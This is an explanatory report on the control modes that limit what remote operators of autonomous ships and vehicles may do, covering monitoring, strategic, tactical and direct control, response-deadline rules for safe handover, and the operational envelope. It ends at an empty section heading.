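# Control modes that limit what human operators of autonomous vehicles and ships may do

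## Why operators of autonomous systems are given limited authority

An operator control mode is the set of commands that a human operator may give to an automated ship, car, drone or train at a given time. Organisations that run such vehicles often let control-room operators give only some of the possible commands. For example, an operator might be allowed to watch a vehicle and change its route, but not to steer it.

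MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, designed an arrangement of this kind for a dry bulk carrier crossing the ocean with nobody on board. *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014) describes a mode called autonomous control, in which the onboard system adapts the voyage plan when traffic or weather requires it. Where necessary, the system involves the shore control centre, where an operator acknowledges the decision, and the ship then follows the new plan by itself. The operator may approve the route but not steer the ship, because steering from shore belongs to a separate mode, remote control, which has its own direct data link.

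That restriction applies only while the mode is active. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a test scenario in which another ship breaks the collision rules. A red flag appears on the operator's screen, the operator assesses the situation with a supervisor, and remote control follows if appropriate. For precise manoeuvring near a port, the operator goes with the centre's captain to a separate "situation handling room".

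*Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary for autonomous ships from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines automation as the ability of a process to run without human control under specified conditions. Remote operation is the work that people do for a vehicle from beyond line of sight. For road vehicles, the British standards body BSI (2023) includes monitoring, assistance and driving. The people who do this work, called operators, are based in a remote operation centre (ROC), which is away from the vehicle or ship and may have control rooms in several locations. MUNIN's shore control centre was an ROC.

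At sea, theory is well ahead of practice. *New international framework to regulate MASS*, from the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, still describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though trials are growing. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* presents it as a milestone that one company supervises three vessels from shore alongside their onboard crews.

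### Levels of automation and control modes

People often confuse operator control modes, which describe what the operator may do, with levels of automation, which describe what the machine can do. A ship that can avoid collisions by itself keeps that ability whether the operator on watch may take the helm or only look at the screen.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance, and ranked ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything except the execution, which is left to the computer. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level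 6 it informs the person in time to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job. An operator who must approve a new route before the ship follows it is at level 5.

Later writers have cited this list as a scale of autonomy. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) think this is a mistake. They read the ten levels as stages in a decision pipeline, with the human effectively in control up to level 6. Moving from level 2 to level 5 changes how the operator takes part in a decision, but the operator still answers for it, so the system has not become autonomous. They prefer ISO's term "operator control mode" for this range of human involvement, and reserve "autonomous"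 for a process that people can trust to run unsupervised under certain conditions.

Their example is an ordinary ship's autopilot, which can be autonomous or merely automatic while performing the same function. If the operator knows there is no chance of a collision for long enough ahead, the autopilot can sail the ship alone and is autonomous with respect to safe sailing. In waters with obstacles it is merely automatic, because somebody has to keep judging whether it is still safe to use. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts a person early enough to act, it is autonomous again until the alert sounds.

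Rødseth and Wennersberg also make a stronger claim, which is easier to dispute, that autonomy is either present or absent and has no degrees. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compare US policy on weapons and on road vehicles and find that many machines fall somewhere along a spectrum. On either view, what a machine can do is separate from what its operator is permitted to do. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), in a glossary for the European Maritime Safety Agency in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, note that ISO has one scale for human control (C0 to C2) and another for the degree of automation (A0 to A2). Rødseth and Wennersberg concede that their definitions may contain nothing fundamentally new, but say that in their experience of ship risk assessment, the terms make it clearer what people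 and automation each have to do. They offer no comparison to support this, though the autopilot example is persuasive without one.

A single autonomy level for a whole ship would hide differences between its functions. Fire protection may have to run unattended for an entire voyage, while navigation needs a person in busy waters. ISO allows the control mode to change during a voyage or for a specific function, so an operator could have wide authority over the engine and very little over the course.

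### Reasons for withholding commands

An operator ashore knows only what the sensors and data link deliver. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) discusses signal dead zones, jamming, and displays that don't adequately warn operators when data are out of date. Rødseth lists the "loss of ship senses" among the difficulties of designing a control centre, and repeats an old list of false assumptions about computer networks, including that they are reliable and have no delay.

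Communication delay causes more problems the more directly a person controls the vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during a one-second lag, so a remote driver reacts to the scene as it was 14 metres back. The same lag hardly matters when approving a detour. This is probably the best technical argument for letting remote staff choose among plans while the onboard automation steers, though it weakens with faster links and slower vehicles.

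Operators' authority is also limited because one operator may supervise several vehicles. The MUNIN design gave each operator six ships, and an operator who steers one of them is effectively no longer watching the other five. *Remote Operations Centre* (2022), from the equipment maker Kongsberg, sorts its product categories along these lines. High-level commands suit a whole fleet, detailed commands go with a focus on a single vessel, and direct commands to low-level control loops demand high attention on that vessel. MUNIN's simulator sessions weakly support the same point. MacKinnon and colleagues judged the tests of the six-ship control centre mostly successful and those of the remote manoeuvring system not fully successful.

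Limiting operators' authority does not solve the problem of boredom. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already raised concerns about jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do. The shipping journal Hansa (2021) expects underload to be the greater risk in a mature ROC, followed by information overload when something goes wrong. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, therefore looks for displays that help an operator quickly understand the situation again. Restricting the operator's commands could even make matters worse, because a person who never steers gets no practice at it.

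Operators also differ in ability. The hazards of remote operation listed by Neurohr and colleagues include operators who lack skill, for example with a joystick, or who don't know the particular vessel. France requires a remote operator of an automated road vehicle to hold the driving licence for that category of vehicle, according to *Remote intervention* (2024) by its transport directorate, DGITM. Shipping is less strict. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships, and existing seafarer training standards "may be considered" for ROC roles, according to The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO*. Until the requirements are firmer, a centre has good reason to reserve direct steering for people who have shown that they can do it.

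Limits on commands also help to settle who is responsible. Rødseth and Wennersberg insist that only one party, human or automation, is in control at any moment, and the same logic applies between humans. If an operator, a supervisor and a captain could all send rudder commands to the same ship, it would be hard to tell whose decision had caused a collision, both for the three of them at the time and for anyone investigating afterwards. MUNIN's designers assumed that the captain of the centre would be legally responsible for every vessel under its command, much like a captain on board, and this gives the captain an interest in who else can control those vessels.

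The last reason is security. An intruder who takes over a workstation can send any command that the workstation can. Maritimeducation's *IMO MSC 111 Explained*, a secondary account that draws on a Lloyd's Register report, lists navigation, propulsion and collision avoidance among the functions that a compromised remote operations centre could affect. An attacker can do less with a workstation that can only approve routes generated on board, provided that the ship itself rejects all other commands.

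### The duty to intervene

One objection to limiting operators' authority is that a person who is answerable for safety must be able to act. The IMO code supports this objection fairly firmly, although it is not mandatory. It has been in force since 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). Onboard and remote crew responsible for managing an autonomous ship should be able to supervise the system, verify its decisions and intervene or override if required, according to the summary of the code in Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

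Rødseth and Wennersberg, who do not object to limited modes, accept much of this. They have little doubt that a ship needs a captain somewhere with some control over it. Components will eventually fail, and ships will meet conditions their designers did not prepare them for. Somebody will then most likely have to step in, if only to restore normal functions or salvage the ship.

How far an operator's authority can be limited depends on whether the duty to be able to intervene falls on each operator or on the operation as a whole. If it falls on the operation as a whole, a front-line operator does not need control of the helm, as long as someone with wider authority can take over in time. If each responsible operator must be able to override the system, a post limited to watching and telephoning a supervisor seems hard to defend, while one with a stop button might be acceptable. The summary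 of the code fits the second reading better, though the words "responsible for managing" also allow the first. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points to a related contradiction in the draft between mandatory human oversight and the definition of an autonomous ship, which the drafters acknowledged but did not elaborate on.

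Giving operators more commands does not guarantee better oversight. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. Similarly, an operator who confirms every route that a ship's software generates does little supervising.

### Procedural and technical limits

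An organisation can limit an operator by rule or by design. Under a procedural limit, the steering command would work, but the operator is told not to use it. Under a technical limit, the system rejects the command. ISO defines an operator control mode as a working mode, "sometimes supported by technology or procedures", that represents the class of actions expected of the operator. This definition covers both kinds of limit. It also covers modes that nothing enforces, since support is only "sometimes" present and the expected actions need not be the only ones permitted. A company's statement that its remote staff do not steer could therefore mean that they usually don't, that they are told not to, or that the system prevents it.

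The limit associated with MUNIN's situation room seems to be procedural, because it is an instruction to people. MacKinnon and colleagues write that the captain and operator are expected to go there for precise ship handling. The French road rules also work through procedure. DGITM distinguishes an operator, who intervenes according to the system's procedures and operating methods, from a supervisor, who is responsible for checking that those procedures are put into practice.

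A competent operator can break a procedural limit in an emergency if they see that doing so is safer. But a procedural limit does not stop an intruder, and it does little to stop a tired operator from pressing the wrong key. A technical limit stops both, but it just as reliably blocks a correct command in a situation its designers never considered.

### Names for the modes

Writers name the modes differently and sometimes use one name for different things. ISO lists monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control, and uses "strategic control" to mean instructions to an entire fleet. Porathe, in *Människan och de autonoma skeppen*, lists monitoring, indirect control, direct control and situation handling. For Firlej and Taeihagh, direct control concerns how far a system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override it, and indirect control is how far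 its performance can be trusted.

The rest of this report uses the four ISO names with slightly different boundaries, which fit both cars and ships. Monitoring means observing and assessing without giving commands. Strategic control means setting goals, missions or routes. Tactical control means changing a single vehicle's plan or manoeuvre while automation carries it out. Direct control means commanding steering, speed or other basic functions. Choosing a new destination port is therefore strategic control here but tactical control under ISO's definitions, and changing a waypoint is tactical here but direct under ISO's.

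## The four control modes, from watching to steering

The four modes are easiest to tell apart in a single example. Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is heading up a narrow channel at 8 knots under automatic control. A fishing boat lies one nautical mile ahead, near the right-hand edge of the channel, so the ship will reach it in seven and a half minutes. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel engaged in fishing must not impede other vessels in a narrow channel, but the ship must still act if a risk of collision develops. The ship's radar has detected the boat, and the planning software has plotted a course that passes 60 metres to the left of it, as far away as the channel allows. The radar has not detected the boat's net, which stretches 80 metres from the hull, across the ship's planned course.

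The MUNIN project's design would have avoided this situation by keeping a crew on board in coastal and busy waters and leaving the ship unmanned only on the open ocean (Burmeister, Bruhn and colleagues, 2014, *Can unmanned ships improve navigational safety?*). Neurohr and colleagues describe a more ambitious ship that approaches a difficult harbour under automation, with support from an operator ashore and a crew on board who can take over some tasks.

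### Monitoring

In monitoring mode the operator may gather information but may not act on the ship, except that ISO lets the operator adjust equipment that the ship's necessary processes do not depend on, such as external lights or cameras. Kongsberg's *Remote Operation Centre* describes the lowest of its four levels of interaction similarly, with "no control over critical systems" and support based on live or historical data. The automation still chooses the route, speed and avoidance manoeuvre.

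On a display like MUNIN's, the operator would see nine status panels for the ship, each topped by a coloured flag. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, yellow means that the operator should check something and red means that the operator must act at once. In the channel the flags may well stay green, because the automation has a plan that satisfies its own limits. The operator turns a camera towards the fishing boat, zooms in and notices a line of floats. But the operator is not allowed to send the ship a new waypoint or a lower speed, or even to mark the net on its chart, because any of these would influence the plan.

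An operator who cannot command the ship can still talk to people. In the control station that Neurohr and colleagues model, the operator can either take control of the ship or communicate with other people, including those on other ships and at the local traffic service. A radio call might resolve the encounter by persuading the skipper to haul in the net. It could also make things worse if the two agree on a way of passing that the ship's software has no information about. ISO's definition concerns the ship's own processes, so it does not restrict radio calls. The horn is harder to classify because it is part of the ship but is meant to influence others.

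Monitoring needs less attention per ship than the other modes that deal with one ship at a time, so one operator can monitor several. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, note that a six-ship plan like MUNIN's, meant for quiet open seas, gives each ship about ten minutes of inspection an hour. They doubt that it would work, since current interfaces struggle to support monitoring even one uncrewed vessel. MUNIN's simulator sessions were more encouraging. But even with a perfect display, each ship would go unwatched for fifty minutes an hour, and the whole encounter with the fishing boat could begin and end in that time. Someone who monitors several ships therefore depends on alerts, which come only if the automation detects a problem, and in the fishing boat encounter it has not detected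 one.

The typical mistake in monitoring is to miss something. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which the operator and the system both overlook a hazard because the information is wrong, late or unreadable. An operator who also has the right to take over may do so needlessly, at the wrong moment, or not at all when it is needed. Monitoring alone does not give the operator that right. The glossary by Jung and colleagues has a separate entry for "supervision", which means overseeing a system while standing by to intervene.

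### Strategic control

ISO compares strategic control to a master's standing orders on a conventional ship. The operator instructs a whole fleet, and each ship's automation follows the instruction when it applies. Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a strategy for saving fuel under certain conditions. Setting a single ship's destination and route also counts if strategic control means setting an aim and leaving the means to the automation.

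Kongsberg's nearest equivalent is "supervision". In this mode, high-level commands go to "digital orchestrators", the company's term for software that coordinates a vessel's systems. The system may request help from the operator.

In the example, the operator sees a chart of all the company's ships with their routes and arrival times. The fishing boat is at most a small symbol on it. The operator may send the ship to another port, tell it to wait outside the channel in future, or require every ship in the fleet to pass fishing boats at a distance of at least 100 metres. The operator may not choose how this ship gets past this boat. The 100-metre rule would happen to keep the ship clear of a net that neither the software nor the operator knew about. The channel has no room to pass at that distance, so the software would have to drop its plan and slow down behind the boat.

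Operators can sometimes achieve the effect of a command they are not allowed to give. In this mode, an operator may not order the ship to slow down but can give it a later arrival time. A ship with ten nautical miles to go might be due in 75 minutes. If the operator adds half an hour and the software spreads the delay evenly, the ship slows to about 5.7 knots and reaches the fishing boat three minutes later than it otherwise would, which might allow enough time for a radio call.

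A strategic instruction can also determine how much the ship does without approval. Burmeister and colleagues describe a ship that makes minor changes of course and speed on its own within a "predefined frame of freedom". It may avoid another vessel without permission, but it needs an acknowledgement from shore to detour around heavy weather. This division seems sensible, because operators usually have hours to respond to a forecast storm but may have only minutes to respond to a nearby vessel. Whoever sets the frame influences every later encounter, including those that no operator hears about.

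Operators need to give each ship little attention during the voyage, but they must think carefully about the instruction beforehand. The obvious mistake is to give an instruction that is right in general but wrong for one ship. The 100-metre rule is reasonable in open water, but in the channel it could leave the ship waiting for as long as the boat keeps fishing, with other traffic queuing behind. There is little published analysis of fleet-wide instructions. Zhang and colleagues find that human errors arise mainly when operators decide whether to take over a ship and when they handle it afterwards, and fleet-wide instructions involve neither.

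### Tactical control

ISO's main example of tactical control is the minimum distance at which a ship may pass others. The operator changes the distance and the ship works out the avoidance manoeuvre. Another example is the delay before the bilge alarm, which warns of water in the bottom of the hull. Neurohr and colleagues also include decisions about routes and speeds that the operator makes with the automation.

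Speed commands are near the boundary between tactical and direct control. An operator who tells the planning software not to exceed 4 knots is giving a tactical command, because the software still has to make a plan, while an operator who sets the engine's thrust is giving a direct one.

An operator in this mode would see the channel in detail, with the ship's intended course, the predicted passing distance of 60 metres, and perhaps an alternative in which the ship slows to 4 knots. At that speed the ship takes 15 minutes to reach the boat, and the skipper has time to clear the channel. An operator who has spotted the floats may choose the slower plan, raise the minimum passing distance for this ship, or mark the net as an area to avoid. The operator is not allowed to turn the rudder or stop the engine. This restriction becomes a handicap if the software produces another unsuitable plan,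 because the operator can only change the conditions again and wait for a new plan while the ship gets closer.

Kongsberg calls its version "intervention". The operator can override algorithms' decisions, but has to concentrate on one ship and keep concentrating on it after giving the command. In one of MUNIN's test scenarios, the ship had to give way to another vessel. The system carried out the manoeuvre by itself, but the operator had to keep watching until the situation was over.

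The typical error is accepting a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to delayed feedback, confirmation bias and an incomplete picture of the situation. The 60-metre plan looks fine on a chart that doesn't show the net, and an operator who expects the software to be right has no obvious reason to check the camera. Operators can also reject a good plan, which wastes time and may put the ship in a worse position.

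Better explanations might help. Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems present their reasoning and the alternatives with each decision. They also report that explanations improve operators' understanding more reliably than their trust. For the fishing boat, a justification of the chosen course would help little, because the reasoning is sound given what the radar has detected. A list of the obstacles the software considered would help much more, because the operator could see that the net was missing from it.

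### Direct control

Most people picture direct control when they hear "remote control". Neurohr and colleagues describe an operator who overrides the automation and controls the ship, for instance in a lock or at a berth where the automation has reached its limits. ISO's definition is broader and covers operations to control any specific function or parameter, such as changing which generator or pump is on standby. An operator can therefore have direct control of a pump while the automation steers the ship.

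It is important to name the function as well as the mode, because an operator who directly controls steering and thrust may still have no authority over the ship's destination or the fleet's standing rules. Such an operator has hardly any navigational commands left to request. The automation decides little about the course but continues to run the rest of the ship. In MUNIN's remote control mode, for example, control from shore overrides the ship's own control, but the ship still supplies navigational data, according to Rødseth.

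In the channel, the operator sees the camera view, the radar, and a display of heading, speed, rudder angle and engine state. The operator may turn the rudder, reduce thrust or go astern. There is no room to the right of the boat, and the net blocks the way to the left, so it makes sense to slow down early. But a rudder works only if water is flowing past it, so an operator who cuts the thrust too far in a cross-current can lose control of the heading and drift into the net.

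Zhang and colleagues list manual errors that include wrong rudder angle, wrong thrust, bad timing, failures of communication and confusion over roles. They also mention the loss of "ship sense", the feel for a vessel's motion and surroundings that seafarers have on board. They describe a bridge simulator test in which an operator had either radar alone or radar and a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was more cautious and safer, and said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. One operator's choices are weak evidence, but it is plausible that remote operators steer differently depending on what they can see.

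In the same review, Zhang and colleagues draw on an analysis that identified about 51% more scenarios for faulty decisions under remote control than under remote supervision. They infer that remote control is more mentally demanding. They may be right, but the figure compares numbers of possible scenarios, which depend on how finely the analysts divided them. It does not measure how often operators make mistakes or how hard they have to think.

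Direct control takes up all of an operator's attention. In its presentation, Kongsberg offers monitoring, supervision and intervention for autonomous vessels and mentions direct control under a separate category, remote control. The presentation is sales material and places no limit on what a customer's operators may do, but Kongsberg treats steering from shore as a separate product, which an owner of autonomous ships might not buy.

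### Other names for the modes

For road vehicles, SAE J3016, a taxonomy from the engineering body SAE International, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that cannot continue by itself. The assistant might look through the vehicle's cameras and confirm that an object in the lane is an empty bag, or suggest a path around roadworks, but the vehicle still does the driving. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time.

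Remote driving is another name for direct control. Remote assistance is close to tactical control, but a remote assistant responds to a problem the vehicle has encountered, whereas a ship's operator in tactical control may change a plan that was working well. Sometimes the assistant only identifies an object and leaves the decision to the vehicle. An assistant who supplies a long series of very short paths, however, is close to driving. Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do.

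The table matches these and other terms to the four modes. The sign ≈ marks an approximate match.

| Vocabulary | Monitoring | Strategic control | Tactical control | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | monitoring | ≈ strategic control (fleet-wide only) | ≈ tactical control (includes a new destination) | ≈ direct control (includes moving a waypoint) |
| Kongsberg, *Remote Operation Centre* | monitoring | ≈ supervision | ≈ intervention | direct control |
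| Supervisory, indirect and direct control | no separate term | ≈ supervisory control | ≈ indirect control | direct control |
| MUNIN's shore tasks, from Rødseth | remote monitoring | no separate term | ≈ monitoring/investigation | remote operation |
| SEAMLESS levels, from Braga and Fjørtoft | ≈ L3 and L4 | ≈ L3 and L4 | ≈ L2 | ≈ L1 |
| Remote supervision and remote control modes, from Zhang and colleagues | ≈ remote supervision | no separate term | ≈ remote control | remote control |
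| SAE J3016 | no separate term | no separate term | ≈ remote assistance | remote driving |

In MUNIN, the shore centre's tasks depend on the state of the ship. The centre monitors the ship remotely while it follows its plan, monitors and investigates while the ship adapts the plan, and operates the ship remotely when a person takes over. A fourth state, fail-to-safe, is not in the table. In Rødseth's description, there is no communication in that state, so the shore centre can only start planning how to recover the ship.

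The SEAMLESS row is the weakest. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025) set out the levels used in SEAMLESS, a research project whose work includes autonomous barges, in *MASS operations in port calls*. At L1 the operator has full control by levers and push buttons. At L2 and L3 the automation does the work, with continuous supervision at L2 but not at L3. These levels grade what the automation does, so an operator supervising an L2 docking manoeuvre might have permission to correct it or only to watch. The matches in the table follow how Braga and Fjørtoft use the levels. They associate L3 and L4 with normal operation, L2 and L3 with a ship's request for assistance, and L1 with a call for direct control. L4 adds little, because its definition refers back to constrained autonomy, which is already L3.

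Rødseth and Wennersberg also use a scale based on how quickly a person must be able to respond, with the levels operator exclusive, operator assisted and constrained autonomous. They use the control modes to describe how an operator acts while controlling the ship, and note that monitoring can also happen while the automation is in control.

The vocabularies are less compatible than they may look in the table. Under remote supervision, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the operator decides only whether to take over. Everything after that is remote control, including accepting a plan that the system proposes. Approving a detour and turning the rudder therefore fall under the same mode, so a company could not use these two names to permit one and forbid the other.

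"Supervisory control" causes the most confusion. In the table it matches strategic control, but writers often use it for everything short of manual control. Rødseth and Wennersberg apply it to all ten of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, from nearly manual work to full automation. "Supervision" is no more precise. In Kongsberg's scheme, an operator who supervises can send high-level commands, but in the glossary by Jung and colleagues, supervision means overseeing and standing by. If a company says that an employee has supervisory control of ten vehicles, the employee may or may not be allowed to reroute one of them.

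An engineer might use "indirect control" for an operator who changes a plan and lets the machine carry it out. The term has another meaning in writing about governance. Firlej and Taeihagh use it for trust in a system's performance, which they connect with control through design. Their material includes a US defence directive that requires developers to verify the hardware and software of autonomous weapons and test them realistically. Engineers may do all of that long before anyone uses the system. So a ship could be under thorough indirect control in this sense while nobody is in the control room, which is nearly the opposite of what an engineer would understand by the term.

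The names may not be final either. ISO published its vocabulary as a technical specification because the field is still developing. It has since closed a review of the 2022 edition, which remains in force for now.

### Whether a more direct mode gives more authority

For one function of one ship, the four modes can be ranked reasonably well from monitoring at the bottom to direct control at the top. Someone who can turn the rudder can achieve almost anything that a change of waypoint would achieve, and sooner. Rødseth and Wennersberg hint at such a ranking by calling the modes "four levels".

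Ranking the modes from watching to steering fails when they apply to different numbers of ships. Suppose each ship in a fleet of thirty meets one fishing boat a day. An operator who cuts the fleet's minimum passing distance from 100 metres to 50 affects about 900 encounters in a month, many of them while that operator is asleep, whereas one who takes the helm in the channel affects a single encounter. The operator at the helm can do more damage in the next two minutes, but over the month the one who changed the fleet setting probably has more influence on whether somebody gets hurt.

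ISO's comparison with standing orders also suggests that more direct control does not mean more authority. On a conventional ship, the master writes the standing orders and a helmsman may have the wheel. The helmsman has the most direct control of anyone on board but ranks below the master and has very little authority, since the job is only to steer the course ordered.

Even on a single ship, the order of the control modes can be a poor guide to how much an action matters. Changing which pump is on standby is direct control, but it hardly matters on most days. Lengthening the delay on the bilge alarm is only tactical control, yet it means that people find out later if the ship is taking on water.

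From strategic to direct control, commands generally become more specific and take effect sooner, and each ship needs more attention. Monitoring fits this pattern less neatly, since watching one ship closely can take more attention than giving instructions to a fleet.

An organisation will give some people too much authority if it treats the modes as ranks, so that permission to steer includes permission to do everything less direct. A skilled ship handler needs to control the rudder and thrust of one ship, but doesn't need to change the passing distance for the other twenty-nine. The manager who sets that distance may never have handled a ship from a screen, and should not be able to take the helm.

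## How response deadlines decide which mode is safe

Permission to steer a ship is of little use if the operator reaches the controls too late. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, describe this problem using two times. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. Both times change with the situation, including the weather, the traffic and what the operator is doing.

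Suppose the automation sounds an alert. The operator will be ready after T_MR at the latest, and the automation will cope until T_DL at the earliest. If T_DL is longer than T_MR, the operator is ready in time even if the slowest possible response coincides with the shortest possible deadline. If T_DL is shorter, there may be a period when neither the automation nor a person can keep the ship safe. An operator may therefore leave the controls only while

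T_DL > T_MR

Comparing the average response time with the average deadline would not be enough to show that a mode is safe. If an operator takes one minute on average to respond and the automation can operate without help for two minutes on average, the operator will still be late whenever a response is too slow for a short deadline.

The rule has to hold for as long as the operator is away. An operator who will be one minute from the controls may leave when T_DL is ten minutes, but the automation has to keep recalculating T_DL and sound the alert before it falls to one minute.

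T_MR also depends on what the operator may do, because the definition requires someone who is ready to take the actions that keep the ship safe. An operator in monitoring mode might look at the right screen within five seconds, but if the ship needs steering and only a supervisor may steer, T_MR includes the time it takes to fetch the supervisor. This is one reason control rooms have tiers of staff. Under tactical control, the time the software takes to make a new plan also counts against the deadline.

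### Degrees of automation and human control

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl use the two times to define four degrees of automation and four degrees of human control.

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: T_DL = 0 | None: T_MR is infinite |
| 1 | Partial: T_DL > 0, but the automation cannot calculate it | Available: T_MR above about 20 minutes |
| 2 | Constrained: T_DL is longer than some time t, and the automation can calculate it | Discontinuous: T_MR above about 1 minute |
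| 3 | Full: T_DL is infinite | Continuous: T_MR about 0 |

The 20 minutes are for a crew who are asleep and have to get to the bridge, and the one minute is for people who are awake but busy with another task. Both figures are rough, and the real values depend on each operator's procedures. The degrees are also too coarse for applying the rule, because "Available" has no upper limit. A crew in that category might need 25 minutes or 50, and a designer has to know which.

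The most important distinction in the table is between partial and constrained automation. Partial automation may well sail the ship for an hour without trouble, but it can't calculate in advance that it will, so somebody has to judge whether it is safe to look away, much as an officer does with an ordinary autopilot. Constrained automation calculates the deadline for the operator's response and warns the operator early enough to meet it.

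Some combinations of automation and human control are impossible, such as low automation with nobody at the controls. Most ships would move between the possible ones. Rødseth and colleagues give the example of a ship whose bridge is empty on a night with good weather, when the ship uses constrained automation and the crew is available. In port, the same bridge is fully staffed, with low automation and continuous human control.

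Rødseth and Wennersberg later reduced the combinations to three cooperation modes. In operator exclusive mode, both times are zero because the automation cannot handle the conditions and a person must be at the controls, able to intervene immediately.

In operator assisted mode, the automation can control the ship, but its response deadline is unknown. The operator remains in control and may leave for short periods on their own judgement. The definition still sets T_MR to zero, although an operator who has left needs some time to return. During that absence, the operator relies on a guess about the traffic instead of a calculated deadline.

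In constrained autonomous mode, T_DL is longer than T_MR. The automation is in control, and the operator is free to do something else until an alert sounds.

These cooperation modes determine which operator control modes are sufficient. While a ship is in constrained autonomous mode, the operator on watch can safely be limited to monitoring, as long as T_MR allows for someone with more authority to arrive. Once the ship leaves that mode, a person takes over and needs tactical or direct control, depending on the situation, to keep the ship safe.

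### The operational envelope

Car engineers use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. It doesn't cover what people contribute. Rødseth and colleagues wanted a broader term for ships because they expect people and automation to share control for a long time. Their term, operational envelope, covers the conditions in which the whole system may operate and who is responsible for what in each. ISO's definition explicitly includes the operator control modes. A harbour that the automation cannot enter by itself can therefore be inside the envelope if an operator with direct control is there to steer.

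Rødseth and Wennersberg describe three nested domains. The largest is the operational envelope. Inside it is the operational design domain, where the automation can control the ship, and inside that is the constrained autonomy domain, where the automation can also warn an operator in time. The ship is in constrained autonomous mode in the innermost domain, operator assisted mode in the rest of the design domain, and operator exclusive mode in the rest of the envelope. The fallback states, such as stopping and holding position, are outside the envelope.

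The constrained autonomy domain has to be smaller than the design domain because an alert at the design domain's boundary would come too late. Suppose a ship approaches a harbour at 10 knots, or about 310 metres a minute, and its design domain ends at the entrance. If the operator needs one minute to respond, the alert must sound at least 310 metres before the entrance. If the crew are asleep and need 20 minutes, it must sound more than three nautical miles before. The constrained autonomy domain is therefore smaller when the crew are asleep, even though the ship and its software are the same.

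The idea of constraining a ship's autonomy predates the use of these two times. *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* (Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, 2018) proposed programmable limits, such as how far a ship may deviate from its planned speed or track before it must alert the crew. Such limits are easier to program than a deadline, but a fixed distance is a poor substitute for calculating time, because a deviation of 200 metres may leave hours to respond in mid-ocean and less than a minute beside a reef.

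A ship has many functions, and each has its own deadline. Rødseth and colleagues take the shortest as the deadline for the whole ship:

T_DL(c) = min over j of T_DL,j(c)

Here c is the current state, including weather, traffic and the condition of the equipment, and j indexes the functions. If navigation can continue for ten minutes without help but the cooling system for only three, the ship's deadline is three minutes. This calculation is right if one operator handles every function. If an engineer handles the cooling and a navigator the steering, it makes more sense to compare each function's deadline with the response time of the person responsible for it.

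Rødseth and colleagues illustrate the envelope with a voyage in Norway between Orkanger and Trondheim. The voyage has ten legs and port operations each way, and they group these twenty into six types of situation. They then divide energy production, cargo handling and navigation into eight combinations of conditions and responsibilities. For example, navigating in port and navigating in dense traffic count as the same operator-controlled function.

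They also require that the conditions for any one function not overlap and that the conditions together cover the whole envelope. Otherwise, the question of who is responsible could have two answers or none.

### An illustrative encounter between two ships

Suppose two ships are approaching each other in open water at a closing speed of 24 knots. The automation on one ship detects the other at 6 nautical miles, 15 minutes before they would meet. If the ship needs the last 5 minutes for its avoiding manoeuvre, an operator has to be ready within 10 minutes, so T_DL is 10 minutes.

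An operator who is one minute away from the controls has nine minutes to spare. A sleeping crew who need 20 minutes would arrive five minutes after the ships had met. To let them sleep, the automation would have to detect the other ship more than 25 minutes before the meeting, at a distance of more than 10 nautical miles. In general:

detection distance > closing speed × (T_MR + time for the manoeuvre)

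Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the closing speed is 36 knots, the ships meet in 10 minutes and T_DL is only 5 minutes. If the other vessel is a small boat that the radar first detects at 2.5 nautical miles, a closing speed of 24 knots leaves a T_DL of 75 seconds, barely enough for the operator one minute away.

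An operator who leaves the controls when the screen is empty relies on the automation to detect whatever appears next. The response deadline therefore depends on the hardest vessel to detect that the ship might plausibly meet, such as a small boat. A deadline calculated for large ships would be too long.

By the same reasoning, cars have much shorter deadlines, because they drive faster and have less room. Rødseth and colleagues see this as one reason shipping can rely on human intervention more easily than road transport can.

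### Thresholds for calling the operator

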